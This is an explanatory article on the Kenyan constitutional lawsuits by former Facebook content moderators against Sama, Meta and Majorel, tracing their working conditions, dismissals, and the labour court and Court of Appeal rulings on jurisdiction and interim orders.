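# Kenya's trade union federation COTU(K) and the content moderators' lawsuits against Sama and Meta

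## Facebook moderation in Nairobi and Daniel Motaung's suit, 2019 to January 2024

Two lawsuits in Kenya concern whether Meta, the owner of Facebook, is responsible for the treatment of people who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi as employees of another company, Sama. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, brought the first in May 2022, and Kiana Monique Arendse and more than 180 other moderators brought the second in 2023. No final judgment on Meta's liability is known in either case. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026), dated 17 November 2026, described the dispute as still open and reported that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation concerned with Africa's technology sector, was calling for compensation.

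### How the work was organised

A content moderator reviews posts on a social media platform and decides whether they break its rules. Sama, formally Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, did this work for Facebook in Nairobi from March 2019 until early 2023. According to *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, a February 2022 TIME article by Billy Perrigo, nearly 200 young people from across Africa worked in Sama's office when the magazine investigated it. Between them they spoke at least 11 African languages.

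Annpeace Alwala, a Sama vice-president, said in an affidavit that Meta Platforms, Inc., the American company, outsourced moderation to Sama's parent company, which subcontracted it to Sama, and that Sama hired the moderators. On her account, Sama and Meta therefore had no direct legal relationship. The labour court summarised the affidavit in its June 2023 ruling in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). According to that summary, Alwala also stated that Sama itself entered into two service contracts with Meta, one for moderation and one for annotation (labelling data for AI systems). The two statements can hardly both be right as they stand, and resolving the conflict would require seeing the contracts.

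Sama accepts that moderators applied Meta's policies and could do the job only through SRT, a system built for that purpose. The two sides disagree about who was in charge. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, an Ethiopian moderator, stated that Meta controlled the training materials, the software, the standards, the number of moderators, their pay and the psychological support. Alwala replied that Sama's managers, not Meta's, tracked the work and enforced the quality standards.

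Lemma says she was recruited through an April 2019 advertisement for Amharic-speaking call centre agents in Nairobi. The employer promised more than $500 a month, a work permit, an air ticket and a month's accommodation. Her offer letter called the post "Content Moderator", but she said she had no idea what this meant until training, after she had moved to Kenya. The training lasted about a month and covered Facebook's policies and the categories of violation, with tests at the end. Sama responds that the letter was clear, that recruits saw samples of the content before they started, that wellness professionals assessed their resilience, and that anyone could turn the job down. This response doesn't address the difficulty of refusing for someone who had just emigrated to take the job.

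Lemma also stated that she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day. Her colleague Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan put the working day at eight hours, which allows about 58 seconds per item at 500 items and 29 seconds at 1,000. Sama says moderators had an hour for lunch and two 15-minute tea breaks. If those came out of the eight hours, the figures drop to about 47 and 23 seconds. Lemma described an instruction to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video and then decide. At 1,000 items a day, a moderator would not have had time to do that unless much of the queue was text or pictures that took less time.

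Sama denied the targets. Lemma had said moderators were expected to average 60 seconds or less per item, and Alwala objected that 1,000 items at 60 seconds each would have meant working some 16 hours a day. The exact figure is 16 hours and 40 minutes, but Lemma alleged 60 seconds as a maximum, so the calculation doesn't refute her. Alwala's stronger point was that under Sama's written performance policy, she said, neither speed nor volume could put a moderator on an improvement plan or lead to dismissal. These claims come from competing affidavits, and no trial is known to have tested them.

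Pay figures vary because they measure different things. Motaung's 2019 contract gave him KSh 60,000 a month, while Perrigo reported that some employees earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Two weeks after his article, Sama announced a rise of KSh 20,000 a month for every moderator. Perrigo (2022) calculated in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* that this took the lowest-paid to around KSh 50,000 a month after tax, or $2.20 an hour over a nine-hour day. They had therefore been taking home about KSh 30,000. Motaung, whom Sama had recruited from abroad, was not among the lowest-paid. He told the BBC that he had earned about $2.20 an hour (Igunza and Sippy, *Meta loses bid to block Kenya court case*).

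The content the moderators reviewed is less disputed. Gebrekidan, who covered posts in Amharic and Tigrinya, described watching one video after another from the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, much of the footage showing mutilated bodies and killings. The first time she saw a person killed on live video, she stood up and screamed without realising it. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor. She said the counsellors were not qualified psychologists or psychiatrists and did little more than nod and listen for 30 to 45 minutes. She also said a non-disclosure agreement kept her from talking about the work at home.

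Sama described the service very differently. It said moderators had accredited counsellors on call around the clock, a scheduled session every two weeks, and software settings that blurred images, muted videos or turned them black and white. It put the medical cover for mental health at KSh 1,000,000 for hospital stays and KSh 50,000 for outpatient care. Therapy falls under the outpatient limit, which is less than one month of Motaung's salary. Even if the counsellors were well qualified, moderators may not always have been able to leave their desks to see them. A former counsellor recalled in Nairobi Law Monthly's *Meta and Sama face legal action in Kenya* that managers regularly refused to let moderators take "wellness breaks" because of the effect on productivity.

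### Organising, dismissal and the TIME investigation

Motaung signed his contract in February 2019 and stayed in the job for about six months. The first video he remembers moderating was a livestream of a beheading. In mid-2019 he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union, as TIME reported in *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*. They called it the Alliance and wanted better working conditions and health cover, and full, regular wages.

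The moderators threatened to strike within seven days unless pay and conditions improved. Sama flew two executives from San Francisco to Nairobi, according to TechCabal's *Facebook under fire for poor treatment of African content moderators* (2022), which drew on TIME's reporting. Motaung was then filing the papers for a trade union. Within weeks Sama dismissed him, accusing him of action that put its relationship with Facebook at "great risk". Several employees told TIME that Sama called the other moderators expendable and said they should resign or go back to work. The moderators backed down before the seven days ran out and got no pay rise.

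Sama denied that there had been a strike and has maintained in court that it dismissed Motaung lawfully. On the reported facts, workers had only threatened to strike, but that doesn't answer Motaung's complaint that he lost his job for trying to form a union. The "great risk" accusation, if TIME reported it accurately, supports his complaint because it ties the dismissal to the organising and not to the quality of his work. It also suggests that Sama had its client in mind when it acted, though it doesn't show that the client asked for anything.

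TIME was the first to report the story, on 14 February 2022. The pay rise followed in March. Motaung then sent Meta and Sama a letter with 12 demands, as Foxglove's *Clean up your workplace or we'll see you in court* recounts. Foxglove, a London legal non-profit that had worked with Facebook moderators since 2019, helped him with the letter, as did the Kenyan law firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates. The companies' replies did not satisfy him, and he sued on 10 May 2022.

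### The court, the petition and the answers

Motaung filed a constitutional petition in the Employment and Labour Relations Court (the labour court), which has exclusive power to hear employment disputes at first instance. A constitutional petition asks a court to find that someone has violated rights in the Kenyan constitution and to order a remedy. The choice mattered because Meta had signed no contract with any moderator. In an ordinary dismissal claim, an employee sues the employer on the contract, but a petitioner can sue anyone they accuse of violating or threatening a right.

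The petition also named ten interested parties, which neither sue nor are sued but can take part in the case because the outcome concerns them. Nation.Africa's *Meta loses bid to get out of rights violations case* lists mostly government bodies, such as the ministries of labour and health, the tax authority and the data protection commissioner, along with the human rights group Katiba Institute and the national trade union federation, COTU(K). The rulings in Motaung's case record no argument from COTU(K).

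Motaung sued on behalf of himself and all current and former moderators at the Nairobi office, more than 240 people by his lawyers' count. He invoked fifteen articles of the constitution, including those on forced labour, human dignity, privacy, freedom of association and fair labour practices. Nzili & Sumbi Advocates' *Whistle-blower sues Facebook and agent, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited* (2022) sets out the accusations. The most serious is human trafficking, based on how Sama recruited moderators. Sama allegedly advertised for "Zulu Speaking Call Centre Agents" and similar roles, told successful applicants what the job was only after they signed, and left them stuck in traumatic work far from home. Motaung himself had first heard he was shortlisted for "Quality Analyst". He also alleged unpaid overtime, unequal pay, unlawful deductions, relocation allowances that Sama never paid in full,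 and the breaking of the union.

He asked for 16 separate remedies. The most far-reaching was an order treating the moderators as direct employees of Meta. Others included:

- an independent audit of human rights and psychological health at the office, with recommendations to the court within 30 days;
- a permanent ban on interfering with the moderators' right to unionise, and a notice affirming that right in Sama's office and on Facebook's internal network;
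- payments to every current and former moderator for the violations, and to cover lifetime treatment for mental illness caused by the work;
- repayment of unlawful deductions, and copies of all payslips.

Sama answered on 16 May, and the Court of Appeal later summarised its grounds in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023). It argued that Motaung could not sue because he was a foreigner living outside Kenya, that he could not claim for people he had not identified, and that his dismissal was lawful. It also defended Meta, objecting that the court had no jurisdiction over a foreign corporation.

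On 30 May, Meta Platforms, Inc. and Meta Platforms Ireland Limited asked the court to throw out the petition against them. They argued that they did not reside or trade in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to them, and that Motaung had a contract with Sama but not with them. They appeared under protest, only to make this objection, and did not respond to the accusations. Motaung replied that Meta assigned and supervised the work, supplied the tools, and earned advertising revenue and paid taxes in Kenya. He considered Meta the true employer and Sama its agent.

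In late June lawyers for Meta and Sama also asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, arguing that his statements could prejudice the case. Perrigo (2022), in *Human Rights Groups Call on Facebook to Drop 'Racist' Attempt*, reported that more than 80 rights groups, activists and technology figures had urged Facebook in an open letter to drop the request. Accounts of the outcome differ. The court reporter Wangui wrote in *Facebook parent company Meta loses bid to terminate case in Kenya* that the court had barred Motaung from prosecuting the suit "in other forums". Alwala stated in May 2023 that Sama had e-mailed its employees about a court order not to discuss the matter in the press. The signed ruling of February 2023 contains no such order. The court probably did impose some restriction in a separate direction, but its exact terms and duration are unclear.

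### The ruling of 6 February 2023

Justice Jacob Gakeri decided Meta's application in *Daniel Motaung versus Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited* ([2023] KEELRC 320). Under the relevant procedure, a court gains jurisdiction over a defendant when the claimant serves, or formally delivers, the court papers. If the defendant is abroad, Order 5 of Kenya's Civil Procedure Rules requires the claimant to get the court's permission, called leave, before serving them. The High Court explained in *Mwilu v British Broadcasting Corporation* (2024) that an application for leave needs evidence that there is a good cause of action and of where the defendant can be found, and that the judge must be satisfied that the case is a proper one for service outside Kenya.

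Motaung had skipped the first step. His lawyers had delivered the petition to Anjarwalla & Khanna, the Nairobi law firm that had answered the demand letter on Meta's behalf, and the firm had accepted it. Motaung's lawyers argued that this was enough. They also argued that a company doing business in Kenya needed no special treatment.

Gakeri rejected both arguments. He held that the law firm's acceptance did not remove the need for leave. Motaung also had to prove that Meta did business in Kenya, which in the judge's view meant showing that it had registered and kept an office as the Companies Act requires of foreign companies. The register was open to inspection, but Motaung had produced mostly unauthenticated printouts from the internet. Gakeri concluded that the court was "not satisfied that it has assumed jurisdiction over the applicants".

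That test is strict, and odd for a company whose product is online. On Gakeri's reading, a foreign firm that had never registered could have millions of Kenyan customers and still not count as carrying on business in Kenya. The tenth interested party had given the court a similar warning, arguing that Meta's objection would make multinationals immune from Kenyan employment disputes.

Although Gakeri had agreed with Meta so far, he refused to remove it from the case. He noted that Sama had employed Motaung and that, on the face of it, Meta was not a party to the contract. But Motaung alleged that Meta was also his employer, and the court had yet to hear evidence on the dealings between Meta and Sama, so Gakeri considered it premature to strike Meta out. Motaung could still correct the missing leave, and Gakeri thought it fair to let him, since dismissing the claim over a procedural fault would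 leave its central questions unanswered. He rejected Meta's application and left the costs to depend on the outcome of the case.

Gakeri accepted a large part of Meta's argument on jurisdiction, but he gave Motaung an opportunity to bring Meta before the court properly. Much of the press simplified this. TechTrendsKE's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued in local courts* was a typical headline. Igunza and Sippy reported that the judge had rejected Meta's argument about jurisdiction, and Amnesty International Kenya (2023) welcomed a ruling that the case was justiciable under Kenyan law. They were right that Meta had tried to get out of the case and failed, but JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) was more accurate, reporting that Gakeri found it premature to strike out the case.

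The stronger reading of the ruling still appears in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias 2026). It says that Motaung's team successfully argued that Meta was a party to the employment contract, and that Meta's extensive operations in Kenya helped convince the judge. The first claim contradicts the ruling, in which Gakeri found that Meta was not a party on the face of the documents and left the rest for trial. For the second, Nothias quotes a passage about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp being offered to the Kenyan public. That passage is from paragraph 8 of the ruling as Kenya Law publishes it, where Gakeri summarises what Motaung had pleaded. Later in the ruling, he found that Motaung had not proved it.

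When Meta appealed, Motaung described the ruling differently from the headlines. In an affidavit of May 2023, he told the Court of Appeal that the labour court had agreed with Meta on the need for leave, and had not assumed jurisdiction before he obtained it. This description served his interests because it made the appeal look pointless, but it is accurate.

Meta's lead counsel, Fred Ojiambo, complained that the judge had never decided whether Kenya's constitution and laws extend to foreign corporations, according to NTV Kenya's *Court declines application by Meta to suspend ruling*. His complaint was fair, because Meta had raised the question directly and it is not among the three issues that Gakeri set out to decide.

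### Leave to serve Meta, January 2024

Motaung applied for leave on the day of the ruling. Gakeri declined to pause the case for Meta's appeal and told the parties to file their arguments on the application before 14 March, K24 Digital reported. By then Sama had announced that it was ending its moderation work and laying off its moderators, many of them potential witnesses for Motaung. The decision did not come until 23 January 2024, a delay Gakeri blamed on a series of applications and counter-applications and on settlement talks that had lacked good faith.

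Meta opposed leave on much the same grounds as before, arguing that Kenyan proceedings would infringe the sovereignty of the United States and Ireland and that Motaung's only contract was with Sama. Sama objected too, but it had missed a four-day deadline for its affidavit and the judge struck out the objection. In the ruling, [2024] KEELRC 7, Gakeri observed that Motaung did not deny having a written contract with Sama. His case rested on allegations that went beyond the contract, and he wanted the chance to prove that the Meta companies were what the judge called "significant actors" in what had happened to him. Only a hearing could establish whether they were. Gakeri found this a proper case for service outside Kenya and allowed Motaung to deliver the petition to Meta's addresses in the United States and Ireland, and by e-mail. Meta would then have 21 days to enter an appearance. Motaung's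 lawyers later told the Court of Appeal that they had served both companies by international courier and e-mail, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024).

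## The 2023 redundancies and the moderators' joint petition

### Sama's exit and the switch to Majorel

On 9 January 2023, four weeks before Gakeri ruled in Motaung's case, Sama invited its Facebook moderators to a town hall meeting. The next day managers, including the chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told them that Sama was ending its content moderation work and that their last working day would be 28 February. Sama said publicly that it would cut about 200 jobs, 3% of its staff, while Foxglove counted 260 moderators in Nairobi, according to the news site Context. The moderators also cited the figure of 260 in court.

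Sama gave different audiences different reasons for the redundancies. TIME's *Sama and Meta are co-defendants in a Kenyan lawsuit* quotes Sama blaming the "current economic climate" and announcing a return to annotating images and video for AI systems. The redundancy notice cited the same change of focus. The moderators remembered managers telling them at the town hall that Meta had refused to renew the contract, which Sama denies. But according to the moderators, Sama's notice to the Nairobi County labour office gave the loss of its service contracts as the reason. Both explanations could be true, since a company about to lose its only moderation client might well decide to leave the business. However, Sama did not explain how they fit together, and Kenyan law requires an employer to prove a genuine reason for redundancy.

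The moderators believed that the companies were punishing them for Motaung's lawsuit. They pointed out that after he sued, Sama left vacancies unfilled and moved people whose contracts expired after September 2022 onto monthly contracts. Those changes are consistent with retaliation, but also with a plan to close the department, and Alwala, the Sama vice-president, stated that Sama had decided to close it in 2022.

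On 18 January Sama moved the last working day to 31 March, telling staff that this would give them more time to prepare. Alwala later told the court that Meta had asked for the extension so that its new contractor could finish setting up. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's position that it had no role in or influence over the redundancy process. Meta evidently had a say in when the dismissals took effect, though this doesn't prove that it ordered them.

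The severance package consisted of 15 days' salary for each year of service, an extra month's salary, payment for unused leave and any overtime or bonuses owed, a one-way ticket home and a year of counselling. For someone with two years' service, the first two items came to about two months' pay. The moderators alleged that Sama would pay only those who signed a promise not to disparage it. Sama replied in a March 2023 statement that it was withholding no "lawfully owed compensation". Both claims could be true if the condition covered only the extra month, which Sama described as a voluntary payment.

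Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg, was meanwhile preparing to take over from Sama. Its director said it had spent about KSh 200 million by 1 March, including on recruitment, accommodation and permits, but attached no supporting documents. Many Sama moderators applied for the new jobs. One of them, called David in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lawsuit alleges discriminatory hiring practices*, never heard back, and none of his colleagues got an interview. The moderators alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Majorel answered that it alone chose its staff and had no reason to retaliate over a lawsuit it wasn't involved in. It also noted that the e-mail Lemma produced as evidence only acknowledged her application.

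Most of these moderators were foreigners who could live in Kenya only because of work permits tied to their jobs. Some were refugees who said Sama had let their papers lapse. Lemma's alien identity card had expired in September 2022, and she considered Ethiopia too unstable to return to. Ethiopian refugees also feared revenge from warlords and propagandists whose posts they had taken down. Sama offered flights home and said that anyone who had arranged their own immigration status was free to stay, which was little help to those who had relied on the company to arrange it.

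### The petition and the number of petitioners

The moderators filed a constitutional petition in the labour court on 20 March 2023 against Sama, Majorel and both Meta companies. The first listed petitioner was Kiana Monique Arendse, a 24-year-old South African who had joined in 2021. Mercy Mutemi of Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, the firm acting for Motaung, represented the moderators.

The moderators asked the court to declare the redundancy unlawful, give them their jobs back and award them a year's gross salary for unfair termination. They also claimed KSh 50 million each in damages: 10 million for unfair labour practices, 20 million for violations of constitutional rights and 20 million for harm to their mental health. They sought another KSh 1 million for anyone Majorel had turned away for having worked at Sama. The moderators also asked for lifelong treatment for mental illness caused by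 the work, and backdated pay of KSh 400,000 a month, compared with the 60,000 promised in Gebrekidan's offer letter.

Counts of the petitioners range from 43 to 187. Forty-three people filed the case, and on 13 April the court allowed others to join. A week later, the Employment and Labour Relations Court's ruling in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) states that "183 other petitioners" had joined the first 43, which would make 226. But the list of names at the top of the ruling ends at 183, so 183 must be the total and about 140 people had joined. That total may be slightly high, because the name Dawit Birhane Berhe appears twice. The June ruling went back to the old title, "Arendse & 42 others".

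Several accounts give 184, including Mc Laughlin's *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* (2023). Kiplagat's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* (2024) gives 186, and Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) gives 187. The higher figures may come from the title of the 2024 appeal, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*. Those 187 respondents include Motaung, who has his own case, and Sama, which is not a moderator. The named list of 183 is the safest count, and allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) still gave that number in February 2026.

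### Justice Nduma on jurisdiction, 20 April 2023

Justice Mathews Nduma, called Nduma Nderi in much of the press, heard only the moderators' side before granting temporary orders on the day they filed. He stopped the dismissals, barred Meta from replacing the moderators, and barred Meta and Majorel from rejecting qualified applicants for having worked through Sama. He also let the moderators serve the papers on Meta in the United States and Ireland, so they avoided the procedural mistake that had delayed Motaung's case.

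Four days later, Meta asked him to cancel the orders and remove the company from the case. As in Motaung's case, it argued that it had no presence in Kenya, did not trade there and employed none of the petitioners. It also argued that the moderators had hidden their written contracts with Sama, which it called the decisive fact. Sama did not challenge the court's jurisdiction.

Nduma first considered whether Meta could raise its challenge as a preliminary objection, which lets a party stop a case early on a pure point of law. Under the East African precedent *Mukisa Biscuits* (1969), a party raising such an objection must argue as if the other side's facts are correct. The moderators had pleaded that Meta owned their digital workplace, supervised them and was their actual employer. Meta disputed these facts without filing an affidavit. Nduma thought the disputed facts needed a hearing, so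 the objection failed.

He then rejected the argument that the court was reaching beyond Kenya's borders. He reasoned that a court acts extraterritorially when the alleged violations took place outside its territory. These had allegedly taken place in Kenya, in a workspace that Meta provided, and it made no difference whether that workspace was physical or virtual. His reasoning focused on where the moderators said Meta had harmed them rather than where Meta had its offices.

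The moderators had no contract with Meta, but Nduma held that "privity of contract is not an essential element" in showing that someone with control and authority over another person violated their rights. Privity is the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe duties under it. He relied on *Rose Wangui Mambo v Limuru Country Club* (2014), in which three High Court judges had held that petitioners could bring into a case anyone they accused of infringing their rights, with liability to be decided later. The moderators could therefore sue Meta without its signature on their contracts. They would still have to prove control to win, and Nduma expressly left open whether Meta was "in fact and law" their employer.

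Nduma briefly distinguished Gakeri's February ruling on the ground that Motaung had not obtained the court's permission before serving Meta. He did not require proof, as Gakeri had, that Meta had registered and kept an office in Kenya. He treated proper service and alleged violations in Kenya as enough.

### Justice Ongaya's interim ruling, 2 June 2023

Nduma had just begun his leave when he gave his April ruling, and the application for longer-lasting orders went to Byram Ongaya, the court's principal judge. Before turning to the main issues, Ongaya struck out much of the companies' evidence on formal grounds. Meta's only affidavit, from its Dublin lawyer Joanne Redmond, was dated 8 June 2023, although Meta had filed it on 9 May. Ojiambo, Meta's counsel, called this a clerical slip, but Ongaya thought it cast doubt on whether Redmond had ever appeared before the notary. He also struck out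 Majorel's affidavits and two of Sama's because the advocates who administered the oaths had no current practising certificates. He let one long affidavit by Alwala stand. Ongaya remarked that Redmond's affidavit had mostly concerned points of law that Meta's counsel had argued anyway. Even so, he had no sworn evidence from Meta when he went on to decide what its role had been.

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as anyone who has "entered into a contract of service" to employ a person, and the definition includes the employer's agent, foreman, manager or factor. To identify the employer, Ongaya used a test from *Cable & Wireless v Muscat*, a 2006 English Court of Appeal decision. Under that test, one side must be obliged to provide paid work and the other to do it, and the side providing the work must have control. The wages may be paid through a third party.

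Ongaya read the evidence as showing that Meta met each part of the test. It owned the moderation work and supplied it item by item through SRT, the software the moderators used. It also used SRT to set targets for speed and accuracy and to track time away from the screen, including bathroom breaks. The results affected the moderators' pay, which came from Meta through Sama. Sama recruited and trained the moderators, provided an office and managed personnel. Ongaya concluded that the Meta companies were the "primary or principal employers" and that Sama was their agent. Because the Act counts agents as employers, Sama was also an employer. He put Majorel in the same position.

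Meta and Sama had a substantial answer. The moderators had written contracts with Sama, Kenyan law permits outsourcing, and Alwala had sworn that Sama's own managers were in charge. Ongaya accepted that Meta could outsource the work but objected that the companies had not shown him the contracts dividing an employer's duties between them. The e-mail offering Gebrekidan her job also did not identify her employer, although a Sama director had signed the later extension. In *Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics* (2022), the parties had produced the outsourcing agreement, and the court found that the contractor was the sole employer. Meta might therefore do better at trial by disclosing its contracts, if they place the employer's duties on Sama.

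The ruling is less convincing where it treats Sama as having confirmed the moderators' account. Alwala had admitted only that they worked on Meta's content through SRT, not that Meta used it to measure each person's performance or set their pay. Ongaya also quoted *Everret Aviation v Kenya Revenue Authority* (2013), in which a High Court judge had called control and integration into the business "no longer conclusive" and stressed documents and the method of payment, both of which Sama could use in its argument.

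The finding about Meta largely determined the finding about redundancy. A job is redundant when the employee's services have become superfluous. Sama argued that it had abolished every moderator's post because Meta had been its only client and it had no moderation work left. But Facebook still needed people to review posts from eastern and southern Africa, and Majorel had hired staff to do so. If Meta was the principal employer, the work had only moved from one agent to another. Ongaya added that, even considering Sama alone, its shifting explanations did not show a valid reason. This second ground matters because the first would fail if a court found that Sama was the only employer.

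The moderators also challenged the redundancy procedure. Sama said it had notified the labour officer and held four consultation meetings, on 18 January and on 2, 21 and 28 February. It had issued the termination letters on 8 February, so the last two meetings came after the decision they were supposed to inform. Sama argued that the talks had covered more than money and that staff could suggest alternatives through feedback forms. The moderators said nobody had discussed keeping them on in other posts. Sama later wrote in an updated statement on its website that many former moderators had moved to other roles in the company.

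To get an interim injunction in Kenya, an applicant must show a case likely to succeed and harm that damages could not repair. If still in doubt, the judge decides on the balance of convenience. Meta, Sama and Majorel all argued that damages would be adequate compensation. Justice Ongaya disagreed. He reasoned that the moderators would scatter, some to countries with doubtful health care, with illnesses that might be permanent, and that they could not pursue the case effectively from abroad. However, Sama had estimated that keeping them until 30 April alone would cost KSh 22.9 million, plus KSh 17.9 million for work permits and security bonds.

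Ongaya's main orders were to last until the court decided the petition:

- Meta and Sama could not carry out the redundancies or worsen the moderators' terms, and contracts due to expire would continue.
- Meta could not use Majorel or anyone else to replace the moderators unless they kept their jobs on the same or better terms.
- Meta and Majorel could not reject qualified applicants for having worked through Sama, and none of the companies could retaliate against moderators for suing.
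- Meta and Sama had to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness counselling".
- Meta and Sama had to regularise the immigration status of foreign moderators and protect them from deportation "at all costs".

He also told COTU(K) and four public bodies to review the law on digital work.

Ongaya granted the hiring order because nobody seemed to contest it and because its terms were, in his words, "a declaration of the law" against discrimination. He made no finding that a blacklist existed, although Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* presented the order as based on proof of one in recruiters' text messages. Foxglove also announced that Facebook was the "true employer" but acknowledged that the court would have to confirm this in the main case.

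Ongaya stated firmly that Meta "were" the principal employers, but he was deciding an application for interim orders without a trial, and he quoted a Court of Appeal decision warning judges not to conduct a "mini trial" at that stage. The whole ruling, including his view of Meta, was therefore provisional, and the Court of Appeal set the orders aside in September 2024.

### Mediation, unpaid wages and contempt

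The June orders left two groups of workers competing for the same jobs. Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs* put the number of people affected at about 500. This roughly matches the 260 at Sama plus the 230 Majorel said it had already recruited, many of them also foreigners. Majorel's recruits had no work to do while the orders stood.

Ongaya had encouraged the parties to settle, and on 23 August they agreed to mediation. VOA reported that lawyers for all sides signed an order that gave the parties 21 days and named Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, and Hellen Apiyo, the acting labour commissioner, as mediators. If the talks failed, the case would go back to court.

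The 21 days ran out in mid-September, but the talks continued until 16 October, when Mutemi told Nduma that they had failed. She said that the moderators had attended every session and supplied the information the companies asked for, while the companies, especially Meta, kept asking for more time and refused to accept responsibility. Foxglove's *Back to court* quotes her as saying that an offer of "a very small amount" arrived only at the end of the previous week. According to Muthoni (2023), in *Ex-Facebook staff to sue Samasource, Meta for contempt*, the companies' lawyers told the court that they had thought the talks were progressing and had woken that morning to letters saying she was withdrawing. The accounts agree that a sudden withdrawal followed a late offer, but differ on whether the offer was serious, which is impossible to judge without the sum. Nduma regretted a missed chance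 to set an example for multinationals that outsource labour in Kenya.

Mutemi then returned to two pending applications for contempt of court, which concerned wages and the dismissals. Sama had stopped paying some moderators. According to The Standard's *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, Sama said that their contracts had lapsed and that it was paying those whose contracts still ran. Before June this argument had some merit, because the March orders, as Nduma described them in April, prevented dismissals but did not extend contracts that expired by themselves, such as Gebrekidan's, which was due to end on 5 April. The argument no longer applied once Ongaya's order extending such contracts took effect. Meta continued to deny being the employer, and Redmond said Meta knew nothing of the problems raised by people she called former employees of Sama.

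People Daily's *Judge says Zuckerberg, contractors not in court contempt* (2023) reported that the moderators wanted the court to summon Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and make him pay KSh 10 million for each day of disobedience since 20 March, a total of more than KSh 1 billion. Nduma refused on 7 December 2023 ([2023] KEELRC 3381). He found that the moderators had not proved contempt, which requires deliberate disobedience of an order the person knows about. He said the companies had done "various things which they thought were lawful". He called the request to summon Zuckerberg incompetent and bad in law.

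Business Daily's *Court dismisses contempt charges against Facebook owner Mark Zuckerberg* reports that Sama had put the moderators on paid leave because it no longer had a contract with Meta, and that Nduma accepted that it had to balance obeying the court against staying in business. He also described indefinite leave for lack of work as "constructive termination", meaning it ended the employment in substance if not in name. The court's orders forbade termination, so this description is consistent with his refusal to find contempt only because intent had not been proven. He gave Mutemi 45 days to amend the contempt petition, according to Deutsche Welle's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (2023). He added that at the full hearing the outsourcing firms would have to prove that they had a valid reason for sending the moderators on leave and had followed a fair procedure.

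## The appeals and the wait for judgment, 2023 to December 2026

### Meta's attempt to pause the cases, July 2023

Meta appealed against both the February and the April 2023 rulings, and asked the Court of Appeal to halt the two cases until it had decided those appeals. An applicant for such a pause must show that at least one ground of appeal deserves a full hearing, and that going ahead without a pause would risk making a successful appeal "nugatory", or pointless. On 28 July 2023 Justices Daniel Musinga, Kathurima M'Inoti and John Mativo refused Meta's requests in both cases.

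In Motaung's case ([2023] KECA 996), Kenya's Court of Appeal found one ground arguable, which was whether Gakeri should have told Motaung to apply for leave instead of dismissing the claim against Meta. The judges were much less persuaded by the complaint that Meta was foreign. Nobody denied that this was a labour dispute or said that Motaung had sued too late, and Meta claimed no immunity. Whether being foreign put Meta outside the court's jurisdiction was a matter for evidence at trial.

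Meta failed the second test because nothing irreversible would happen without a pause. The labour court would go on to decide whether Motaung could serve the papers abroad. Meta might win that argument, or could appeal if it lost, and if its existing appeal succeeded, the labour court's decision would lose its effect.

The court also decided the companion ruling in the Arendse case ([2023] KECA 999) on the second test, according to the passage quoted by Musau (2023) in *Court of Appeal quashes Meta's bid to stop suit by content moderators*. Techweez (2023) reported that the judges saw nothing to show that Meta would be less able to defend itself without a pause. Both cases could therefore continue, but the court did not decide the appeals themselves for another 14 months.

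### The judgment against Meta on jurisdiction, 20 September 2024

Musinga, Mativo and a third judge, Asike-Makhandia, delivered two judgments on the same day. The moderators won one and the companies won the other, a split The Standard reported in its headline.

The first, [2024] KECA 1262, dealt with Meta's two appeals on jurisdiction. Meta's counsel, Ms Onyango, argued that once Gakeri found he had not assumed jurisdiction over Meta, he had to stop and strike it out. She also argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply beyond Kenya's borders, and that Sama accepted full responsibility as the employer. Mutemi replied that Meta's appeal in the Motaung case had become pointless, since Motaung had by then obtained leave and served the company. She also disputed that a company needs an office in a country to do business there, citing a 2017 Australian decision, *Valve Corporation v Australian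 Competition and Consumer Commission*, which held that an American company carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned significant revenue from them.

Kenya's Court of Appeal said that Meta's objection rested on claims of fact, that it was a foreign company that did no business in Kenya and employed no moderators, rather than on any real dispute about the labour court's power to hear a labour case. The judges listed the questions that needed evidence: whether Meta ran a virtual business, whether that business was available in Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there, and whether Meta employed Motaung. Meta had filed no affidavit on these questions, but the judges thought that even an affidavit would not have been enough, because contested facts belong in a full hearing. Meta's objection in the Arendse case failed for the same reason.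 The judges added that a court should strike out a claim only when it is hopeless beyond repair.

This reasoning keeps Meta in both cases without deciding whether it should be a party. Meta can still argue at trial that it did no business in Kenya and employed nobody there. The judges also did not choose between Gakeri's strict test, based on registration and a physical office, and the digital test that Mutemi proposed. They were too quick to treat every issue as a question of fact. Whether Kenya's constitution can bind a foreign company is largely a question of law, and Meta had now raised it in two courts without getting a clear answer. The judges even listed as a disputed fact whether the moderators had contracts with Sama, although Sama has always accepted that they did.

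Meta also complained about the temporary orders of 20 March 2023. The labour court's rules limit an order made after hearing only one side to 14 days, with one extension of up to 14 more. In April, however, Nduma had extended his orders until the court decided the moderators' application for longer-lasting protection. The Court of Appeal upheld the extension because Article 23 of the constitution lets a court grant any appropriate relief when someone's rights are under threat. It dismissed both appeals and ordered Meta to pay the costs.

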